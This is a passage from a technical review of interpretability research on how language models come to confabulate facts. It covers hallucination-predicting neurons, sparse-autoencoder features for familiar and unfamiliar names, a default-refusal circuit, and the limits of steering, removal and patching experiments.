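4. They silenced the H-neurons and compared the effect with that of silencing random neurons from the same layers.
5. They compared the selections from different datasets and models. Trivia and biomedical questions shared four neurons, trivia and Natural Questions shared one, and biomedical questions and Natural Questions shared none. No neuron was common to all three.

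The selection isn't wholly arbitrary, because two small random sets drawn from Gemma's 348,160 feed-forward neurons would almost never share four neurons. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 was selected for both trivia and biomedical questions in Gemma, and for biomedical questions in MedGemma. Cavus and colleagues suggest testing it on its own, but most H-neurons have close substitutes, so it may only represent a larger group.

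Unlike Gao and colleagues, they counted a refusal as an incorrect answer, so a question that the model declined ten times went into the "hallucinated" group. Some of the neurons they identified may therefore partly detect refusals, which are the opposite of confabulation.

### Other subjects and other kinds of error

A probe trained on one dataset can predict errors on another even when the two datasets have different H-neurons. In Gemma, the H-neurons for Natural Questions and for biomedical questions didn't overlap, yet Cavus and colleagues' probe for Natural Questions predicted errors on biomedical questions with an AUROC of 0.81. The two-neuron example would lead us to expect this if the probes used different neurons from the same correlated groups. So the lack of shared neurons doesn't mean that each dataset has its own mechanism.

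Transfer is much worse between tasks that have less in common. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained sparse probes on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using trivia, legal cases, financial news, school science, moral judgements and vulnerable computer code. The probes' average AUROC was 0.783 on the domain they were trained on and 0.563 on the others. The gap was between 0.16 and 0.29 in every model. Transfer was best between law and science, with an AUROC of about 0.70 in one direction and 0.72 in the other. The probes trained on code reached only 0.585 on code itself.

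Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons. That may be right, but most of their tasks have little to do with inventing facts. In the financial task, for instance, the model classifies the sentiment of a phrase, and a wrong label counts as a hallucination.

On such tasks, a probe can also predict errors by detecting which answer the model gave. Suppose a model says "yes" too often when asked whether code is vulnerable, and "no" too often when asked whether an action is acceptable. A neuron that promotes "yes" would then predict errors on the code and correct answers on the moral questions. This could explain some of the strangest results, such as the AUROC of 0.210 in one model for a probe trained on code and tested on moral judgements. Vaddi and Vaddi instead suggest that some neurons play opposite roles in the two domains. Comparing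 only cases in which the model gave the same answer would help decide between these explanations.

Fabricated references are much closer to confabulation. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine models produce 108,000 references on computer science topics from memory and checked each field against a bibliographic database and web searches. The author field was the hardest to get right. When Qwen2.5 32B listed 15 references at a time, it got the authors right in 13% of them, the title in 40%, and every field in 8%.

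Chen and colleagues recorded this model's residual stream as it read the finished references, then trained a separate linear probe for each field. The probes had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on their own field but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. They infer that the model encodes errors in each field separately. Narrow training could also explain the result, as it did for many truth probes, because a list of names has very different tokens from a digital object identifier (DOI), the code that identifies a publication. Training one probe on four fields and testing it on the fifth would be more informative.

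To find neurons for each field, they used sparse probes but made the selection less arbitrary. They added a small squared term to the L1 penalty, which encourages the probe to keep correlated neurons together. They then fitted the probe 20 times on random halves of the data and kept only neurons that appeared in more than 60% of the fits and had positive weights. This left 224 of 1.77 million neurons for titles, 78 for authors, 129 for years, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs. When they shuffled the labels, no neurons met these criteria.

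### Silencing and amplifying the neurons

Cavus and colleagues found that silencing Gemma's nine H-neurons for trivia lowered its accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the fall was not specific to the H-neurons. In MedGemma, silencing H-neurons lowered accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%, compared with 50.4% when random neurons were silenced. If the H-neurons caused errors, silencing them should have raised accuracy, or at worst left it much the same if the model declined to answer instead of giving a wrong answer.

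Cavus and colleagues take the statistically significant changes as confirmation that H-neurons have a causal effect. But their significance test compares silencing these neurons with no intervention, not with silencing random neurons. If the effect is real, it suggests that H-neurons help the model answer correctly. The original claim could still hold if silencing them made the model decline more often and so lose some lucky guesses. Counting right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately would test this.

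Vaddi and Vaddi found almost no effect. When they silenced the H-neurons for each domain in three models, using 200 new questions per domain, the hallucination rate rose by 0.19 percentage points, which isn't statistically significant. Tripling the activations lowered it by 0.06 points. They conclude that the neurons' activity indicates hallucination but can't be used to control it. Gao and colleagues' results may still be compatible with this, since they measured compliance with the user rather than factual errors. The neurons could make a model slightly more agreeable without determining whether it gets a fact wrong.

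Chen and colleagues report the strongest effects. They call their test activation patching, but they multiply activations by a constant instead of copying them from another run. The table gives the percentage of references in which each field was correct. In the third and fifth columns, they changed only the neurons selected for that field.

| Field | No change | Own neurons silenced | Random neurons silenced | Own neurons multiplied by 4 |
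|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 40.8 | 27.7 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 31.6 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 55.2 | 49.1 | 38.1 |

Silencing the neurons raised accuracy for titles and authors, barely changed it for DOIs, and lowered it for years and venues. Each condition has about 100 references, so the gains for titles and authors amount to about six references each and could easily be chance. The effects also weren't specific to the field whose neurons were silenced. Silencing the year neurons raised author accuracy to 23.2%, almost as much as silencing the author neurons did, while year accuracy fell slightly.

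The comparison with random neurons looks favourable, but it's odd that silencing a few random neurons out of 1.77 million cut title accuracy by 16 points. In Vaddi and Vaddi's experiments, silencing random neurons changed almost nothing. The control may be noisy, or some of its random sets may have included unusually important neurons.

Amplification had clearer effects. Multiplying a field's neurons by 4 reduced that field's accuracy in all five cases. But amplifying the title neurons also reduced author accuracy to 0% and DOI accuracy to 2.4%, which looks more like a general breakdown in recall than a specific increase in invented titles. Chen and colleagues didn't amplify random neurons, so it's hard to tell how much of this damage would result from amplifying any set of that size.

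We would also expect silencing to have small effects if the model spreads its computation over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap tested this by switching neurons off and found that a model usually keeps recalling a fact correctly until many neurons have changed. Most of these neurons represent something related to the fact, so recall can be distributed and still be interpretable. The study covered facts the model had learned, but if invented answers depend on the feed-forward blocks in a similar way, silencing nine neurons would probably leave an invented answer intact even if all nine contributed to it.

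A better test would therefore silence whole groups of correlated neurons. As a control, it would also need to silence equally large and equally active groups that don't predict errors, since silencing thousands of neurons damages a model whichever ones they are.

### A predictive set and a unique location

The detection results show that a small number of neurons is enough to predict hallucination fairly well. This is mainly evidence about how much information the prediction needs, not about where the model produces its errors. H-neurons could be like the handful of bellwether counties that political analysts can sometimes use to forecast a national election. Other counties would often work as well, and changing the votes in those few would hardly affect the national result.

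To establish a unique location, researchers would have to select the same neurons again on new data and show that close substitutes for those neurons don't have the same effect. In Gemma, most H-neurons fail the first requirement to some degree, and nearly all have substitutes that nobody has tried silencing. Chen and colleagues' repeated fits address the first requirement better, but a group of correlated neurons can be selected consistently and still only occur alongside the errors without causing them.

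Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, select neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, instead of training a probe on labelled examples to find neurons that predict well. Neurons chosen this way steered open models about as well as trained methods did. For confabulation, this would mean looking for neurons that respond to an unfamiliar name and either promote or suppress an admission of ignorance.

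## Features and circuits for known and unknown names

Researchers use sparse probes to find neurons that predict errors. They can also split activations into many simpler parts without using labels, then look for parts that respond to unfamiliar names. This second method has produced the most detailed account of confabulation so far, in which a chat model declines to answer questions by default and a familiar name switches that default off. The model then invents an answer if it lacks the fact needed to answer correctly.

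### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a language model's activations. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a long, fixed list. For an activation x, it first computes a number for every entry j in the list:

zⱼ = eⱼ · x + bⱼ

aⱼ = zⱼ if zⱼ is above a threshold θⱼ, and 0 otherwise

It then rebuilds the activation as

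x̂ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + c

Entry j is called a feature. It reads the activation along eⱼ, and if the result is high enough, it adds a multiple of dⱼ to the reconstruction. Training adjusts all these vectors and thresholds to minimise the average of

L = |x − x̂|² + λ × (number of features with aⱼ above 0)

The first part of the loss penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and the second penalises using many features. Suppose (3, 4) is a common activation. Features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild it as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), while a single feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild it as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). Both reconstructions are exact, but the loss is 2λ with two features and λ with one. Recurring patterns in the activations therefore tend to get their own features, which researchers hope match concepts.

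Researchers name an autoencoder's features after training it, by reading the texts that activate each feature most. The autoencoder's reconstruction of a model's activations can also miss a lot. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* used an autoencoder for Qwen3-1.7B with 32,768 features, 50 of them active at a time, which captured only about half the variance in the activations studied.

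### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando and colleagues used existing autoencoders for two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They collected about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs, and sorted them into known and unknown by testing each model on their attributes. To find features for known names, they computed

separation = share of known names that activate the feature − share of unknown names that do

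and reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown names. A feature that 90% of known players and 10% of unknown players activate has a separation of 0.8. They wanted features that work for every type of name, so they ranked each feature by its lowest separation across the four types. They also excluded features that fired on more than 2% of random tokens.

The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers, around layer 9 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. The feature for known names fires on "LeBron James" and the film title "12 Angry Men", and the feature for unknown names fires on "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name feature fired 53% of the time and the known-name feature 6%. The 53% is fairly low, perhaps because new songs often reuse old titles.

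Familiar names are also easier to predict token by token, so the features might only track how predictable the text is. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on general web text and found correlations of at most 0.07 between the features and token probability.

They then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, although the autoencoders came from the base version. Adding the direction for unknown names raised refusals to almost 100% on questions about unknown entities of all four types. Adding the direction for known names slightly reduced refusals, and in one example it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. Removing the unknown-name direction from the weights sharply reduced refusals.

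The unknown-name feature is active when a model lacks knowledge, but it prevents inventions, so it is not a hallucination direction in the usual sense. In Ardoin and colleagues' work, by contrast, pushing towards real names reduced inventions, perhaps because a direction computed at the end of the question reflects how the model is about to respond more than whether the name is familiar.

The steering vectors that produced these refusals had about twice the norm of the residual stream, and their effect was uneven. Without steering, Gemma answered that Leo Barnhorst, one of the unknown players, was born in Berlin. At steering strengths from 200 to 400 it declined to answer, but at 500 it described Barnhorst as a professional soccer player. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-name direction didn't reduce refusals.

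### Attention to the name

The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. When Gemma recalls a fact about a player, early attention heads gather the name at its last token, and later heads carry attributes from there to the end of the prompt. For Kawhi Leonard, one such head in layer 18 promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", and one in layer 20 promotes "NBA" and "basketball". These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones.

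Ferrando and colleagues reduced this attention to known names by adding the unknown-name direction, and increased it for unknown names by adding the known-name direction. The additions were at most a quarter as strong as those they used for refusals. They compared each feature with ten random features, and the table shows how many of the ten it beat by a statistically significant margin.

| Model | Known-name feature raises attention | Unknown-name feature lowers attention |
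|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the second-best feature for unknown names did much better than the best one, at 9 of 10. So these features seem to influence both whether a model answers and how much it retrieves about the name. Changing them in an experiment may therefore damage recall as well as affect whether the model answers.

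### The default-refusal circuit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this decision through Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. Their method, described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), replaces the model's feed-forward neurons with features from a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what the feed-forward blocks add to the residual stream instead of reconstructing the stream itself. Each feature can contribute to the predictions for its own layer and all later ones.

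The researchers then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. Each arrow shows how much one feature raises or lowers another, and its size is the first feature's activation times the strength of the connection. The graph describes the replacement model, so they test its predictions by changing features in the original model.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name is unfamiliar to the model, and Haiku apologised that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. The graph suggests the following steps:

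1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question.
2. The tokens of "Michael Batkin", together with a general feature for first names, activate "unknown name" features. These strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. The word "sport" activates features that promote naming a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them.

If the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

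Without the chat format, Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". This fits the account, because a model that is only continuing text does not refuse by default. On this account, inventing an answer is the original behaviour, and chat training adds a mechanism that prevents it.

The same mechanism can fail when a name is familiar. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it gave the title of a famous deep-learning paper that Karpathy didn't write. Several of the "known" features from the Jordan prompt were active, but more weakly than for Jordan. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, none of these features was active and Haiku declined. The table shows the results of their interventions.

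| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Activate the "known" features | Haiku names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Suppress the "known answer" features | Haiku sometimes answers with words like "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Activate the "unknown name" features | Haiku doesn't decline |
| A paper by Batson | Activate the "known" features | Haiku invents an answer |
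| A paper by Karpathy | Suppress the "known" features | Haiku eventually declines |

The Karpathy result comes closest to explaining an individual invention, because the researchers took one that occurred naturally, identified a likely cause and made the invention disappear. But they had to suppress the features strongly. A stricter test would set the features to their values on the Batson prompt and check whether the invention still disappeared. The failure to make Haiku decline the Jordan question suggests that the "unknown name" features are only part of the mechanism.

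### What the tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues report that most of their interventions had to be strong compared with the features' natural activations, and infer that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from these successes. Even in these cases, they estimate that they captured a small fraction of what the model does.

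Some of the gaps come from the method itself. In an 18-layer test model, Ameisen and colleagues' largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a test set that excluded the easiest prompts. For a particular prompt, they add error terms that make the outputs match but have no interpretation. They then remove the less important parts of the graph, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by another 20%.

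The method also copies the original model's attention patterns and treats them as fixed. A graph can therefore show what information a head moved from "Michael Jordan", but not why the head attended to that name. Ferrando and colleagues found that the model's familiarity with a name changes this attention, so the graphs for Haiku would not show the effect even if it were large.

A review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers from several organisations reports that other groups have reproduced many attribution-graph findings on smaller open models, but that the error terms are often too large for researchers to trace the important steps. It also notes that each graph describes a single prompt, so a general rule about familiar names needs evidence from many graphs.

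### Models that answer by default

Not every chat model declines by default. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. The model declined 147 questions, all about events after its training data ended, and answered 402 wrongly, including obscure questions about earlier events. Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly. The paper suggests that chat training determines whether a model answers or declines by default.

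A search through the 32,768 features of the autoencoder for Qwen found none that marked wrong answers in general. The features most associated with wrong answers concerned topics and phrasing. We would expect this if a wrong answer is an ordinary attempt made without the necessary fact. But the autoencoder misses half the variance, so it could also have missed a general feature for wrong answers.

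The one feature that stood out for refusals promotes the word "As", with which Qwen usually begins a refusal ("As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023"). Adding its direction made such an opening the most likely next token for all 30 wrongly answered questions tested, but only about a third of the responses became refusals. The rest still gave an answer. Forcing the model to begin with those words, without changing its activations, worked equally well. The feature therefore seems to control how a response starts, not whether the model refuses to answer.

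Steering Qwen away from refusal, along a direction found with a linear probe, turned 77% of its refusals into wrong answers, while 93% of its originally right answers stayed right. Apparently, the model could not have answered the refused questions correctly.

### Silencing 200 features

If features for familiar names work as a switch, changing them should make a model decline more or less often without affecting the facts it can recall. Vicentino tested this in a much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, in the 2026 workshop paper *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*. The best feature at layer 31 is easier to interpret than a trained linear probe, but it separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of only 0.81, compared with 0.89 for the probe and 0.86 for a difference of means.

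Steering with a single feature did not change how well the model's refusals matched its knowledge. Vicentino then silenced the 200 top-ranked features, about 0.3% of the total. The effect differed from that of silencing 200 random features by 4 to 8 standard deviations, which would normally be strong evidence that the features matter.

But a check of the answers showed that the features weren't a useful control for refusals. On questions about known entities, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and right answers fell from 8% to 0%. The remaining responses, presumably mostly refusals, fell from 30% to 23%. So about half of the increase in wrong answers corresponds to the loss of right answers, which wouldn't happen if the features only controlled refusals. Some of the 200 features may help retrieve facts, or the features may influence retrieval through attention, as in Gemma.

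The random control shows that these 200 features matter more than an arbitrary set, but not what they do. The starting accuracy of 8% also makes the result harder to interpret, because the model evidently lacked or failed to recall many of the requested facts about these "known" entities. Testing the model on questions it usually answers correctly would distinguish damage to recall from a change in willingness to answer.

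### Recognising a question without declining it

A model's activations can also clearly indicate that a question has no answer even when the model tries to answer it. In a 2026 experiment, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B received 2,338 answerable questions and 1,031 unanswerable ones, such as predictions about the future and contradictory questions. A linear probe at layer 15, applied just before the response, separated the two kinds with 97.4% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. But the model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and about 27% of the answerable ones, so its refusals were almost unrelated to whether a question could be answered.

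Among the unanswerable questions, the ones the model answered had slightly stronger "unanswerable" readings on average than the ones it declined, so a weak signal doesn't explain why it answered them. Either the model hardly uses this direction when deciding whether to respond, or the direction represents something else. The answerable questions came from existing trivia datasets, while other researchers deliberately wrote the unanswerable ones, so the probe may be detecting a difference in style or topic. Many of the unanswerable questions are also subjective or hypothetical, and a thoughtful response to one of those isn't a confabulation.

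Ferrando and colleagues found that the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, often declines questions about unknown entities. The model seems to link unfamiliar names to refusals, but not unanswerable questions in general. This is better evidence for a refusal switch based on names than for a general assessment of whether the model can answer.

### Failed retrieval and wrong selection

The circuit in Haiku concerns why a model answers at all, whereas earlier work by Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, examined why models answer incorrectly. They gave three models about 80,000 statements to complete with a fact, such as "The capital city of France is", and didn't study refusals.

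They divided recall into two steps. Feed-forward blocks in the lower layers retrieve attributes of the subject, and attention heads in the upper layers select the one needed to complete the statement. To find out which step had failed, they multiplied the output of each feed-forward block at the subject's last token by the model's final matrix. This method, called the logit lens, shows which tokens the block promotes. If the right answer was not in the top 1% of tokens at any layer, they classified the error as failed retrieval. Otherwise, they classified it as wrong selection.

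| | Llama 2 7B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-J 6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct completions | 50% | 25% | 27% |
| Errors from failed retrieval | 22% | 30% | 67% |
| Errors from wrong selection | 78% | 70% | 33% |

Failed retrieval is the error that corresponds to confabulation. In a wrong selection, the model retrieves the fact but gives another attribute that it associates more strongly with the subject.

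However, the method probably overestimates wrong selection. The top 1% of Llama 2's vocabulary is 320 tokens, and each layer is another chance for the right answer to be among them. If the question asks for someone's country, a block could promote "France" because the name looks French, or because the block promotes many common countries, even if the model never learned the fact.

Yu and colleagues used interventions to support their distinction between retrieval failures and wrong selections. They added random noise to the subject's starting vectors to try to make the model prefer the right answer. When this worked, they exchanged the outputs of individual blocks between runs with and without the noise. The lower feed-forward blocks mattered most for errors they had classified as retrieval failures, and the upper attention blocks mattered most for wrong selections. Noise failed to correct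 86% of retrieval failures but only 45% of wrong selections, which fits the idea that the right answer is easier for the model to recover in wrong selections.

Their table contradicts another of their arguments, that models are less certain when retrieval fails. Predictions in those cases have slightly lower entropy than wrong selections (4.54 compared with 4.76), which means the models are slightly more certain.

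### Which inventions a familiarity switch explains

A switch that responds only to names predicts four outcomes:

| | The model has learned the fact | The model hasn't learned the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar name | It answers correctly, as for Jordan's sport | It invents an answer, as for Karpathy's paper |
| Unfamiliar name | It declines, although it could have answered | It declines, as for Batkin's sport |

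The switch explains well why a model invents facts about people and things it has learned only a little about. For example, a model might fabricate references to a well-known researcher's work because the researcher's name may be common in the training data while most of their papers are not. The switch also explains why base models invent answers about anyone.

The suppression of refusals by familiar names doesn't directly explain inventions about completely unfamiliar ones, such as Barnhorst's birthplace in Gemma or the made-up disorder in Llama 3. The model may have a weak default tendency to refuse, as Qwen3-1.7B seems to, or the unknown-name signal may have too little influence on the response. Researchers could distinguish these cases by comparing the unknown-name feature's natural activation on unknown names the model declined to discuss with its activation on those it invented facts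 about. If the activations were equally high, the problem would lie in the later layers.

Errors about facts the model has learned also need another explanation. In Yu and colleagues' wrong selections, the model should answer but chooses the wrong attribute. *HalluSAE* (2026) links some features to swapped numbers and others to swapped entities. A model could make either kind of mistake about a very famous person, so recognising the name wouldn't prevent it.

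The switch can explain why a model answered, but not which answer it gave. Haiku's choice of a deep-learning paper for Karpathy depended on what it had learned about his field. For Batkin, it had little information beyond the word "sport".

A biography of a moderately famous person may contain a correct profession, an invented birthplace and a correct employer, all after the same name. A signal that the name is familiar can't distinguish the correct details from the invented one, so the model would need a signal for each fact. Ferrando and colleagues found a candidate feature in an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B. Just before the answer, it separated right from wrong responses with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it fires on passages about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Steering with this feature partway through a biography would show whether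 it can stop the model from inventing a birthplace without changing the correct details.

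## Removing a direction to test whether answers depend on it

To test whether a model's ordinary answers depend on a direction, researchers can remove the direction and check whether the model stops inventing facts. They can also measure mediation, the share of some cause's effect that passes through the direction. Steering can show only that pushing activations along the direction changes what the model writes.

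Suppose a model answers 90% of questions about familiar names and 30% of questions about unfamiliar ones, so familiarity has an effect of 60 percentage points. Researchers rerun the questions about familiar names, but set the activation's component along a direction to its usual value for unfamiliar names. If the model now answers 75% of them, the direction mediates 15 of the 60 points, or 25% of the effect. A steering experiment can't provide this figure because researchers choose how far to push the activations along the direction, and that push may be far larger than the difference familiarity normally makes.

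### A readable direction that the model doesn't use

A small artificial model shows how a direction can pass the weaker tests and fail this one. Let c be 1 if a name is familiar and 0 if it isn't. An early block writes c × (1, 1, 0) to the residual stream. A probe reads the first coordinate. The model answers if the second coordinate is above 0.5 and declines otherwise. The probe therefore predicts whether the model will answer, but setting the first coordinate to zero doesn't change whether it does.

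| Name | Change | Residual stream | Probe's reading | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | None | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | Answers |
| Familiar | Remove the first coordinate | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | Answers |
| Unfamiliar | None | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | Declines |
| Unfamiliar | Add (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | Answers |
| Unfamiliar | Add (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | Declines |

The probe is perfect because the first coordinate always equals c. Removing that coordinate changes no answers, so the coordinate mediates none of the effect of familiarity. Adding (1, 1, 0), the difference of class means, makes the model answer a question about an unfamiliar name, but only because this vector includes the second coordinate. A perfect probe and successful steering therefore don't show that the probe's direction controls the answer.

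Removing the whole difference of means turns (1, 1, 0) into (0, 0, 0), and the model declines. The result of a removal test therefore depends on how the researcher estimated the direction. The same problem may partly explain why trained probes changed the model's judgements much less than differences of means did in Marks and Tegmark's intervention.

The example can also include a later layer with one neuron, which computes max(h₁ − h₂, 0), where h₁ and h₂ are the first two coordinates, and adds the result to h₂. In an ordinary run the two coordinates are equal, so the neuron adds nothing. If a researcher removes h₂ before this layer, the stream for a familiar name becomes (1, 0, 0), the neuron adds 1 to h₂, and the model still answers. The removal seems to have no effect, although the final decision depends entirely on h₂. Each coordinate mediates 0% of the effect when tested separately,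 but the two together mediate all of it.

The extra neuron also changes the steering result. Adding (1, 0, 0) for an unfamiliar name now makes the model answer through this neuron, which contributes nothing in ordinary runs.

### Playing a scholar from 1500

In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) ran a removal test on models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Ghosh told each model to answer as a European scholar living in 1500, then asked about false claims people believed at the time. The models called 41 to 89% of these claims true, compared with 3 to 6% without the role. Truth probe readings also moved towards "true", as we would expect if the truth direction controlled the answers.

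But removing the truth directions reduced the effect of the role by only 0 to 13%. For example, if the role had raised the share of claims a model endorsed from 5% to 65%, a 13% smaller effect would leave it endorsing about 57%.

A second probe, at the position where the model gives its answer, had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answers, but its direction still carried only 1 to 18% of the effect. A strong correlation can therefore be weak evidence of a cause. Ghosh found similar results when the models wrote full sentences and when they were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights.

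Ghosh infers that some other feature at the answer position carries the effect of the role. The first version of the artificial model would behave this way, but so would the version with the extra neuron. Ghosh tested only linear probes and is less certain about the mechanism than about the effect. Still, the result fits Ying and colleagues' general truth direction, which was easy to read but failed to steer the model towards right answers.

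An earlier role-play study, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), seems at first to give a conflicting result about the probes. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin. For each character, they collected claims that are false today but that the character would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light, and matched false claims that the character would have rejected. They trained probes on Marks and Tegmark's statements and scaled the scores so that the average false statement got 0 and the average true one got 1.

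They also inserted a false claim into the conversation as if the model had said it, and tested whether the model would defend the claim when a user replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They separately tested whether the model relied on the claim when answering a related question. The table compares two ways of training a model to play a character. The first uses 300 answers in the character's voice, and the second, called Open Character Training, also trains the model on the character's values and descriptions of itself. The figures are for claims the character would have believed.

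| Training | Change in probe score | Claims defended | Claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |

After the lighter training, the model played its characters convincingly, but the truth probe's scores hardly changed. The probe does respond to some training, since training a model on harmful advice until it became broadly misaligned raised the scores of some false historical claims by 0.28.

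The two studies may differ less about the probes than they seem to. Sturgeon and colleagues also found that a role lowered the scores of claims the character would have believed less than those of matched claims the character would have rejected. This happened for all 15 characters when a prompt assigned the role. A researcher would therefore see a shift when comparing one set of falsehoods with the other, but very little when checking whether the probe now scores the falsehoods as true. The position of the probe may matter too. Sturgeon and colleagues probed the end of a statement in the user's message, whereas Ghosh also probed the position of the answer, where a probe can pick up the verdict the model is about to give.

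Both studies suggest that a model's assertions can change a great deal without the truth direction mediating the change. Sturgeon and colleagues interpret the small change in probe scores as a sign that the model still represents the modern facts as true. But if Ghosh is right, the model's answers hardly depend on what the probe measures, so probe scores alone are weak evidence about what the model would say or do.

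The follow-up questions are better evidence. In one exchange that Sturgeon and colleagues describe, a model trained to play Darwin asserts that the aether exists, then backs down when challenged and says that physics is beyond its competence. Probe scores weakly predicted which claims the model would defend. It defended about 7% of claims scoring one standard deviation below the mean and 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above.

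Role-play also differs from confabulation. A model playing a scholar from 1500 has presumably learned the modern fact and gives another answer because of its instructions, whereas a model asked for Wilson Brown's birthplace hasn't learned the answer. Ghosh's experiment is good evidence that a truth direction need not control what a model asserts, but it doesn't test whether some other direction controls invented answers.

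### Removing a direction while the model writes

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* tested whether removing a hallucination direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B would prevent hallucination. It didn't, and the signal returned within two or three steps. Steering along the direction didn't reliably change the output either.

The paper's explanation is that hallucination behaves like an attractor. On this account, the activations for right and wrong answers lie in two separate regions, and later computation pulls them back towards their own region after a push. A direction can therefore show which region the activations are in, even though pushing them along it doesn't move them to the other region.

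To test this, the researcher sampled 20 answers to each of 61 prompts and found 27 that produced at least two correct and two hallucinated answers. One was "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", which the model completed with either "Naypyidaw" or "Yangon", the former capital. For eight such prompts, the researcher copied the residual stream at one layer, just after the first generated token, from a correct run into a hallucinated run of the same prompt, and then did the reverse.

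| Patch | Best layer | Average over 28 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Right run into hallucinated run, answer becomes right | 33.3% | 16.0% |
| Hallucinated run into right run, answer becomes hallucinated | 87.5% | 68.5% |

Resampling gave a correct answer 10.4% of the time, and patching from a correct run of a different prompt did so 12.5% of the time. Correcting an answer therefore seems much harder than corrupting it, as the attractor account predicts.

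However, all the controls involve patches into hallucinated runs, so the 87.5% is hard to interpret. An unrelated activation might also spoil a right answer simply by disrupting the computation. We would also need to know how often a right run goes wrong without any patch, because right answers are so rare in fresh samples.

The experiment is also small. Each single-layer figure comes from 24 trials, and the best-layer figure is the highest of 28. Three measurements of the same condition, a correcting patch at layer 20 just after the first token, gave 12.5%, 20.8% and 29.2%. The paper describes its best-layer results as exploratory, and a larger model might behave differently.

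The signal could also return for a simpler reason. Once the model has written "Yangon", later positions can attend to that word and could rebuild the signal from it, even if the residual stream had no tendency to return to a particular region. The paper acknowledges that the first different token changes the input to every later step.

The evidence is weakest for confabulation. Of the 22 prompts about invented things, such as the "Edict of Valstrom", nine produced a hallucination every time, so for those nine there was no correct run to copy activations from. In a separate experiment, a probe applied before the first token predicted each prompt's hallucination rate with a correlation of 0.78 across all 61 prompts, but −0.05 among the 22 about invented things. The probe apparently detected the type of prompt, but not which invented things the model was more likely to describe as real.

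### When a successful patch misleads

Two papers from 2023 gave general warnings about experiments of this kind. They used GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are far weaker than today's models, and later work has qualified both papers.

The first warning concerns subspace patching, which copies only the reading along a direction from one run to another. If h is the activation in the run under test and h* the one in the other run, the new activation is

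h + (w · h* − w · h)w

The strictest test of whether a single confabulated answer depends on a direction would use subspace activation patching, which replaces the activation's component along that direction with its value from another prompt, so the new value is one that occurs naturally. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching can still change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

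Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. For an input x, its hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second coordinate plus the third. The first coordinate has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero in ordinary runs, so the output in those runs depends only on the third.

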